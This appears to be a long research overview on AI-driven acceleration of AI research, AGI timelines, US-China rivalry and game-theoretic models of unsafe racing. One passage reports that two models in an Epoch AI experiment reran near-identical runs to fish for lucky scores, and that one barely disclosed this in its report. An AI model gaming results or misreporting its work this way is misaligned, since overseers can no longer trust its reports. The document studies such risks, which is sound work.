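The dates look too late because they come from a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, and progress has since sped up. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The speedup was mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The model also assumes that research is always limited by compute and never by labor. This rules out recursive self-improvement fast enough to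 drive progress without more chips, which is what most worries many forecasters.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tracks how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. As of August, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, up from about 1 percent early in the year, and collaborated with people on more than 90 percent. It was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured. The rating scale came from Epoch AI, which had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and scored each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the rise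 is too steep for errors in the ratings to explain all of it.

A lab can write code ten times faster and still have to wait for its experiments, so speeding up one task may speed up overall progress by less. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says its staff now write code faster and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to rise by less than those measures do. The company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028.

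The best estimate of the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which had unusually deep access to the company, found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, on an internal index based on Epoch AI's measure of capability. It also found that AI probably caused most of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check much of METR's reasoning, particularly its reasons for crediting AI rather than, say, more compute.

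Doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than two times, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers improve algorithms but don't make training compute grow faster, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's result. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

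AI has performed much less impressively in tests where it worked alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment from October. Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Owen and Bye corrected for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

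Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but barely mentioned it in its report. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still fell short of the paper's result, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

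*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with METR's. An AI that can't finish a project alone can still make a good researcher several times faster, if the researcher picks the ideas and catches the mistakes. The Epoch test also used very little compute by a lab's standards. OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025, about 850,000 H100e, could supply the test's 3,000 chip-hours in about 13 seconds. A lab with that much compute can run thousands of bad attempts, if it can reliably identify the good one.

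### Self-improvement with and without more chips

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help. It says this has not happened yet and would require "enough compute". The main disagreement is over how much compute is enough.

Chips could matter less because AI can find better algorithms for the chips that already exist. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, which leads to the next improvement. Gan's model includes a strong version of this feedback. It covers the period from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, the same amount of compute produces ten times as much research. With compute doubling every six months, the period lasts 18 months. That figure is a judgment borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures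 Project, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

Gan's equations can be solved for other supplies of compute. The period ends when the lab has done a fixed total of research, after adjusting for how much the models help. This would take about 32 months with only the starting stock of chips, and growth in compute shortens it to 18.

| Supply of compute | Length of the period |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months (Gan's assumption) | 18 months |
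| Starts at twice the level, same growth | 14 months |
| Starts at half the level, same growth | 22 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22 months |
| Does not grow | 32 months |

Halving the growth of compute adds about four and a half months in this model, but in Whitfill and colleagues' model it would double the time from 18 months to 36. The results differ because one model assumes that research keeps getting harder, while the other assumes that AI's help makes it easier.

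In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck, which are that extra labor would barely speed up research. But a bottleneck could still appear later, and Davidson thinks that was always the most plausible kind. Some algorithms may also work only at large scale, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, though much of its evidence is secret.

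Chips could also matter more, because AI researchers run on them. Suppose, as Cotra does, that experimental compute and labor count equally:

research speed = *k* × compute^½ × labor^½.

While people do the labor, extra chips add compute but not labor, so under the square-root rule four times the compute doubles the speed of research. Once AI agents do all the labor, four times the compute also runs four times as many agents, which doubles the speed again and makes research four times as fast. America's sevenfold lead in compute gives it a 2.6-fold advantage in speed while people do the labor, and could give it up to a sevenfold advantage once agents do. The real figure would be lower, because thousands of agents would duplicate one another's work. Cotra notes that, similarly, a team of ten people doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

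Automated research could prevent a chip shortage from delaying AGI while also making a difference in compute between two rivals matter more than it does now.

### When forecasters expect AGI

Leading developers expect AGI soon. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he suggests testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. On November 25, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI", a lower bar, before 2028 at more than 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg. Cotra finds that naively extrapolating METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration keeps compounding.

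If Hassabis is right, new chip factories (fabs) will hardly affect when AGI arrives. A fab takes two to three years to build, so one begun today would open at about the time AGI arrived. Nearly all the compute that produces AGI would come from fabs that already exist or are under construction, and the date would depend more on whether those fabs keep running and how labs use the chips. If AGI is instead ten years away, the growth of the whole supply chain matters a great deal, and a long slowdown could delay AGI by years.

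Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital or ministry that gets a much better model still has to reorganize its work around it, and more chips do little to speed that up. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Epoch AI's experiment is consistent with that gap, although the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models still seems to have roughly doubled.

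## Are the US and China racing to AGI, and does their rivalry speed it up?

The United States and China compete hard in AI, but neither government is clearly racing to AGI. Their rivalry probably makes AGI arrive sooner, but by months rather than years, because American companies would spend enormous sums on AI even if China had no AI industry. Nobody has measured the effect, so this is a judgment based mainly on how much AI funding comes from each source.

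Competition between the US and China doesn't prove that both governments want to build AGI first, or that the rivalry brings AGI closer than commerce alone would. Two countries can compete over drones or cloud customers without aiming at AGI. A rivalry can also bring AGI closer even if neither government is trying to build it, for example by getting power plants approved.

### What the US government wants

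In the *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the Trump administration described a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and reap the economic and security benefits. That is mostly a race for market share. The full text, available in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, also calls for "the most powerful AI systems in the world", but the same sentence calls for leading the world in applying them.

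Trump's talk of winning at superintelligence is poor evidence that the US government is trying to build a machine smarter than people. In September 2026 he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that there will be one winner and one loser, according to *特朗普泼脏水* (2026), by the Chinese news site Guancha. But on the same day he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), so in official American usage the term now covers any chatbot on a government website.

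The clearest call for a government race to AGI came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. But US national security agencies seem more interested in buying AI than in building AGI. A new US memorandum gives them 120 days to update how they buy AI so that they can quickly adopt models from several companies, according to an analysis by Fudan University in Shanghai.

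The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September 2026, leaves the pace to the companies too, since it neither sets a goal for AI capabilities nor limits them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord sets out four levels of checks on the companies' systems, some by outside evaluators and an independent board. It has no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

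China matters more as Trump's reason for refusing to slow down. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he told reporters three days before the accord that the US would not be "putting on brakes". He said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Refusing to slow down is different from speeding up, though it could still bring AGI sooner than a more cautious policy would.

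Washington's conditional approval of Nvidia's H200 chip sales to China is the best evidence against a government race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes it as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. That seems right if the race is to AGI, since compute is what Chinese labs lack most. But if the race is to build the largest ecosystem, selling the chips makes more sense, because it keeps Chinese customers on American hardware.

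#### China as an argument against regulation

American politicians and companies often cite China when they oppose rules for AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style regulation. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, its supporters ran ads saying "we can't let China get the upper hand". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) adds that OpenAI warned the government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

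Many of these people would probably favor lighter rules anyway. OpenAI benefits from lighter rules whatever China does. The Action Plan also directed officials to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal AI safety frameworks, a change that has little to do with China.

The argument doesn't always succeed, either. The House passed the moratorium, but it never became law. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on government access to new models before their release. According to press reports summarized by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), Sacks had phoned him to warn that the measure would hurt the US in its race with China. An early draft allowed up to 90 days of access, companies wanted 14, and the final order gave the government 30.

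### What the Chinese government wants

Chinese officials also talk about winning, but usually not about winning a race to AGI. In 2018, four years before the main American chip controls, Xi Jinping first called AI an important strategic lever for "winning the initiative in global technology competition". The rest of his sentence is about upgrading industry and raising productivity. China Central Television's *人工智能蓬勃兴起 锻造高质量发展新引擎* (2026) quoted the line again in July.

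China's main national AI plan, the State Council's "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025, also emphasizes adoption. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet both targets with models well short of AGI.

The bluntest language about racing comes from the Chinese military. Zhang Xicheng wrote in the army's newspaper in November 2026 that China must prepare for AI-driven war before its opponents do (*在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, roughly "Striving to be first on the AI track"). He warned that whoever is half a beat slow will find it hard to catch up. But he was writing about drones, sensing and command systems, and he doesn't mention AGI. In much of the article, he scolds units that receive new equipment but keep planning by old habits.

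Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, according to China Radio International's *习近平：要始终用人类智慧和国际共识引领人工智能发展* (2026). Governments like to sound cooperative in front of foreign guests, so this is weak evidence about what China is doing. The military article was written for Chinese readers, so it is harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

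In the same speech, Xi asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think. Ai and Zhu quote the question in *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), a commentary in the official Guangming Daily that calls for guarding against losing control of AI and helping poorer countries get networks, data and compute. So Chinese officials do discuss very advanced AI, mostly as a danger to manage. But a government that expects machines to think soon also has more reason to want them first.

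Some Chinese companies are much more direct about AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. In both countries, the organizations that openly aim at AGI are mainly companies, and the American ones have much more compute.

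Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". A secret program would look the same from outside. But a crash program would need a lot of compute in one place, and the largest known Chinese data centers have a small fraction of the capacity of the largest American one. A serious Chinese attempt to reach AGI first would probably be visible in the country's data centers before it was mentioned in speeches.

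### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that the idea of an AI race is mistaken. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which the US won by landing people on the Moon. Nothing similar would end the competition in AI, because each side would keep adding capabilities and the other would copy them. They argue that the only lasting way to win a military AI race would be to use a temporary advantage to conquer or permanently disable the rival, or to threaten it with annihilation.

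Arbel and Tokson also argue that moving faster speeds up the rival. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked and where to focus their research, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, where the advantage rests on factories and on skills that nobody has fully written down. They distinguish AI from these cases, but AI chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, so the American lead in compute may last even if the lead in models is short-lived.

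Abiri accepts the goal of national security but argues that deregulation serves it only if three things are true: the American lead lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites a fall in the American performance lead from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Percentages like these mean little, though other measures also showed the gap shrinking at the time. Against the second, he argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. But much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, which are a poor guide to the effects of, say, a mandatory three-month wait before a model's release.

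#### Can talk of a race create one?

Critics also worry that the race could be self-fulfilling. American officials say they are racing China and invest accordingly. Chinese officials can't easily tell whether the investment is for business or domination, so they invest more to be safe. The Americans then cite that as proof of a race. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in safety policy, where each country sees the other as the problem.

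American talk of a race to superintelligence could plausibly contribute to the rivalry, but it can't explain all of it. China had already set up its first big state chip fund in 2014, and Xi was talking about global technology competition in 2018. The American talk could still push China from competing in chips and applications to competing for AGI, though the public evidence for such a shift is thin so far.

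#### Why a lead might be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying ahead in 2024. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let the US use part of it for safety when the technology became most dangerous, and then negotiate a safety agreement from a position of strength. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also favors extending the American lead to gain time and leverage, alongside work on verification and diplomacy. People who hold this view don't necessarily want AGI sooner, because a country can also extend its lead by slowing its rival.

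Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan depends on a government willing to use up its lead on safety work, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is. Trump's remarks about brakes support them, since he treats the lead as something to protect. They add that China might attack before the US got far enough ahead, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in the US. The political analyst Paul Triolo, in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), expects "no winners, many losers" from the rivalry.

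The critics disagree about what a country would gain by winning the race. Arbel and Tokson think the benefits would be small and temporary. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, and their main objection to racing is that humanity might lose control of the superintelligence. If superintelligence would give such an advantage, telling governments that the race has no finish line won't stop them from racing.

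The disagreement is largely about recursive self-improvement, which Arbel and Tokson acknowledge is the best argument for a durable lead. An AI that improves itself could pull away faster than anyone could copy it. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, so that followers catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves. They were writing in May 2026, before METR found that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. That finding makes a widening lead more likely than it seemed in the spring, though it doesn't prove them wrong. The lead is especially likely to widen if labs keep their best models to themselves. In that case the o1 example would be a poor guide, because competitors couldn't learn from unreleased models.

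### How much speed the rivalry adds

On the day it released the Action Plan, the administration issued an order to speed up federal permits for data centers. Businesses welcomed the announcements. The chip designer Arm said they would "accelerate AI data center and cloud infrastructure deployment", in reactions archived by the American Presidency Project. But faster permits only help projects that are held up by permitting. They don't relieve the shortage of memory chips or shorten the long wait for a grid connection, so they could matter more once those problems ease.

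Looser rules have probably saved little time as well. The Biden order that Trump revoked required companies to report on safety, which takes far less time than training a model. Even if fear of China was the only reason that the government's access to new models shrank from 90 days to 30 in the June 2026 order, the change saved roughly 60 days per release at most, and less if officials can examine a model while the company is still testing it. The change affects the release date more than the research, since a lab can use its new model internally while it waits.

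China's third state chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. It could help China a lot over time, but when AGI is first built depends mostly on the leader. Speeding up a follower changes that date only if it overtakes the leader, makes discoveries the leader uses, or frightens the leader into hurrying.

Private spending is much larger. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that they planned to spend up to $740 billion this year. That is more than fifteen times the size of the Chinese fund, though not all of it pays for AI.

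American AI companies have strong commercial reasons to move quickly. Customers want more computing power than the industry can supply, and a company that falls behind could lose its existing business in search, advertising or cloud services. The leading American labs' closest competitors are other American labs, which Arbel and Tokson describe as trading places on leaderboards every month. The best Chinese models are six to nine months behind, so OpenAI has more to fear from Anthropic than from DeepSeek when it decides whether to launch this month or next.

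National rivalry may still affect this spending. Government support reassures investors, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But when American companies respond to a good, cheap Chinese model, that is ordinary business competition. Meta reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had built R1, and it would have done so whichever country R1 came from.

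A simple calculation shows how much of the spending would have to depend on the rivalry to change the date of AGI by much. Suppose, without the rivalry, the world would have a fixed percentage less AI compute at every date, and the total would still triple each year.

| Compute that exists only because of the rivalry | Delay in reaching a given amount of compute without it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 weeks |
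| 25% | 3 months |
| 50% | 7½ months |

The delay to AGI would probably be shorter, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. An effect on the growth rate of compute would matter more than a fixed percentage change in its amount. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year without the rivalry instead of threefold, an amount three years away would take about seven months longer to reach, and an amount ten years away would take two years longer. The rivalry could therefore matter a lot if AGI is far off and governments end up paying for much of the compute. Investors, who expect a return, currently pay for most of it.

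The rivalry also slows AI progress in some ways. It makes labs more secretive, limits cooperation between researchers and keeps Chinese companies from buying the best chips. These effects fall mostly on China, so they probably don't delay the first AGI by much.

### What would settle it

Timing alone can't show how the rivalry affects AI spending. The US introduced its main chip controls in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. Spending then rose sharply in both countries, so attributing the increase to the rivalry requires evidence that ChatGPT didn't cause it.

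Data centers offer a better test. Some projects needed a federal permit, and others, on private land, needed only state and local ones. Researchers would have to compare projects with similar access to power and chips. If those that needed a federal permit sped up after July 2025 relative to the others, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much the federal order sped them up.

Public statements can't settle whether competition with China drives the labs' decisions, because a company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to mention China either way. Internal records could be better evidence. If board minutes show that companies ordered more chips or shortened safety tests because of Chinese progress, the rivalry matters inside the labs. If the reasons recorded are customers and American competitors instead, China is mainly an argument companies use in Washington.

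The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips provides a natural experiment on whether fear of China drives the American labs, because it should widen the US lead without much changing US demand for AI. If fear of China does drive the labs, they should take a little more time over each model in 2027. If they keep up the same pace, commerce and competition with one another are the likelier explanation.

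## When does a race lead both sides to take less care?

Two rivals both take less care when speeding up raises each one's chance of winning enough to outweigh the added danger, or when each expects the other to speed up anyway. Several mathematical models of such races differ on how much a lead, better information or more compute would help, and nobody has measured the quantities needed to tell which model best fits the United States and China.

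### A simple model

The simplest model comes from RAND, an American policy research organization. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two equally matched countries. Each chooses between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by giving up some safety work. They choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and one of them is certain to get AGI. Four numbers describe the game:

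- *A* is the value of getting AGI first.
- *B* is the value of coming second and adopting the other country's AGI later.
- *c* is the cost of the danger from accelerating, such as losing control of the AGI, misuse or war. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates.
- *x* is the chance that a careful country still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore pays if

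(1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* > 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*,

which simplifies to

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. If its rival accelerates, a country bears *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so accelerating is always the better choice.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the outcome depends on whether *c* is above or below 1.2.

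| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 7 each | 7 each |
| One accelerates | 7.2 for it, 4.8 for the other | 6.2 for it, 3.8 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 6 each | 5 each |

With a cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether the other doesn't accelerate (7.2 instead of 7) or does (6 instead of 4.8). Both therefore accelerate and get 6, when each would have got 7 if neither had accelerated.

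With a cost of 2, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gets 6.2 instead of the 7 it would get by being careful. Neither country has a reason to change course alone, whether both are careful or both are accelerating. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. With these numbers, a country should be careful only if it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will be. The required confidence is 1.2 divided by *c*, so it falls as acceleration becomes more dangerous. With a cost of 6, it would be only 20 percent.

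Whether a country needs to trust its rival depends heavily on the assumption that one careless country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second one might add to the danger. Suppose each country that accelerates lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. If its rival accelerated, a country would then get 3.8 by staying careful and only 3 by accelerating too, so it should be careful whatever the rival does, even if it doesn't trust the rival at all.

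### What changes over many rounds

Countries can also change course as the race goes on. In each round of RAND's second version, AGI may arrive, and until it does, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does.

The threat of retaliation can be enough to keep both countries careful, even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with a cost of 1, leaving out the returns from ordinary progress, suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. A country that stops taking care gets 7.2 if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise its rival retaliates, and the country can expect only 6. The average is 6.12, less than the 7 it would get by staying careful. Abandoning care is the better choice only if AGI has more than a five-in-six chance of arriving before the rival responds.

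A round is in effect the time a rival needs to notice and react. The threat of retaliation is strong if AGI is ten years away and each side can spot an acceleration within months. It is much weaker if AGI is a year away and an acceleration could stay secret for most of that year. Large immediate gains from abandoning cooperation also weaken it. If both sides know which round is the last, retaliation can't deter anyone in that round. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides then expect no cooperation in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

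### What unequal compute does

RAND's model treats the two countries as equals, but the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Unequal odds can make only the leader more cautious, and the follower can then start a race that the leader doesn't want. Suppose the leader wins 80 percent of the time if both sides make the same choice, 90 percent if only the leader accelerates, and 60 percent if only the follower does. With the same *A* and *B*, accelerating against a careful rival is worth 0.6 to the leader and 1.2 to the follower. If the downside of accelerating is 1, the leader would stay careful against a careful follower, but the follower would accelerate against a careful leader. The leader would then do best to accelerate too.

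People seem to behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Raising the risk to the participants themselves had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. However, the participants had far less to lose than a government would.

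The best-known model of unequal rivals comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

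In this model, if two teams know each other's skill, the leader's equilibrium safety level equals its lead in skill divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.6. If the leader were any safer, the follower would rather cut its own safety enough to win than lose. A big enough lead removes the danger, while a tight race between enemies is near the worst case.

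In the model, more information can also make a race more dangerous. Suppose two complete enemies have skills anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither knows its own skill or the other's, both choose full safety, because giving up a little safety seldom changes who wins. If both know both skills, the average risk of disaster is 42 percent, because teams that turn out to be close cut safety to stay ahead. By this logic, Epoch AI's public estimates of each country's compute could make a close race more dangerous. But the US and China already know who is ahead, and the model leaves out the main benefit of information, which is that each side could see the other slow down.

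The price of compute also affects how much care developers take. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that split their spending between performance and safety. In the model, when developers are equal, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance rises faster with spending than safety does. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, because that developer no longer has to fear its rivals. When developers differ, subsidizing the more productive one is often better. These results come from solving the model for chosen parameter values, and nobody knows whether safety or performance gains more from extra compute at a real lab.

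### Models from 2026

Newer models add more competitors or let danger build up over time. Most are about companies, so applying them to countries requires some care.

#### Slowing down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of their maximum speed. Danger begins when the more advanced developer gets ahead of safety research. Each developer's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how a suitable average of the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs.

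| Hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They differ because a developer loses less by slowing down together with its rival than by slowing down alone. Either way, it gives up its own growth, but if its rival slows down too, it also avoids the harm from the rival's growth.

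Unlike in RAND's basic model, racing is not stable under some conditions in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This is because only the most advanced developer creates danger, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer until its rival catches up, even if the rival keeps racing. In RAND's model, both countries suffer the full harm if either accelerates, so slowing down alone does nothing for safety. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety research continues at the same pace however fast the developers race. If racing takes researchers and chips from safety work, slowing down has another benefit that their model omits.

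Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a developer keeps new models hidden for a while before release, it can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing fails once this delay gets too long.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models developers that can't restart once they stop. Each developer's rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low enough, both sides race until disaster, even though two rational developers would rather stop together. At intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection of whether the rival has stopped usually helps, but it can backfire because each developer may wait for the other to stop first.

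The two papers' view of information is compatible with that of Armstrong and colleagues. It can be dangerous for rivals to know the race is close, but useful to know the other side has slowed down. An agreement would mostly need rivals to know about slowdowns, though in practice it is hard to get one kind of information without the other.

#### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, as the number of firms grows, they put more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try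 to win. The result depends on that assumption, because a firm that could escape the harm by leaving the race would have a good reason to leave.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But if there are few firms, it can also reduce the risk, because they spend more on safety too. More compute could therefore make a race between two countries safer and a race among many labs more dangerous. RAND treats the countries as the players, but in practice companies largely set the pace, so the real race is probably closer to a race among many labs.

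*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify such a race. Like Gan's earlier model, it covers the period in which AI takes over AI research. In the model, a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it counts only its own share of the danger it adds for everyone. A racing lab therefore accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces danger 33 times as much as the labs would require if they decided together.

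| Scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| One lab of three slows to the pace of the common rule | – | 57% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a judgment by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a starting point. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their compute to capability research, then works out how much the prize must depend on speed to make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to make labs race this fast, but it can't show that competition actually does so. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, competition for the prize explains 44 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent. The common rule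 is drastic, since it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of a lab's compute.

Some of the model's other results depend less on these exact numbers. If every lab raises its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the labs respond by racing faster. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead and the incentive to race would disappear. Chinese labs tend to publish their models, which partly meets this condition, but American labs keep much of their work secret.

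*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may also delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments. Waiting makes most sense for a follower that can copy cheaply. China's labs fit that description better than America's, but they would have to be willing to stay behind.

### Do the assumptions hold?

#### Does the winner take everything?

The more the loser can share in the benefits, the weaker the reason to race. If *B* rises from 4 to 7 in RAND's example, accelerating against a careful rival is worth only 0.6, so even a cost of 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. AI methods do spread quickly, and Arbel and Tokson add in Lawfare that AI products show few network effects, the advantages a service such as a social network gains from having many users. Recursive self-improvement could still let the first country pull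 away, leaving the other with a much smaller share of the benefits.

In RAND's model, losing matters partly because somebody always builds AGI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that both sides can stop. Each country then compares building superintelligence alone with a world in which nobody builds it, so how bad it would be to lose does not affect the comparison. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement to stop is stable once the chance of doom exceeds 10 percent, and the threshold falls to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. If a country doubts that its rival will stop, fear of losing still matters and the essay's conclusion is less reassuring.

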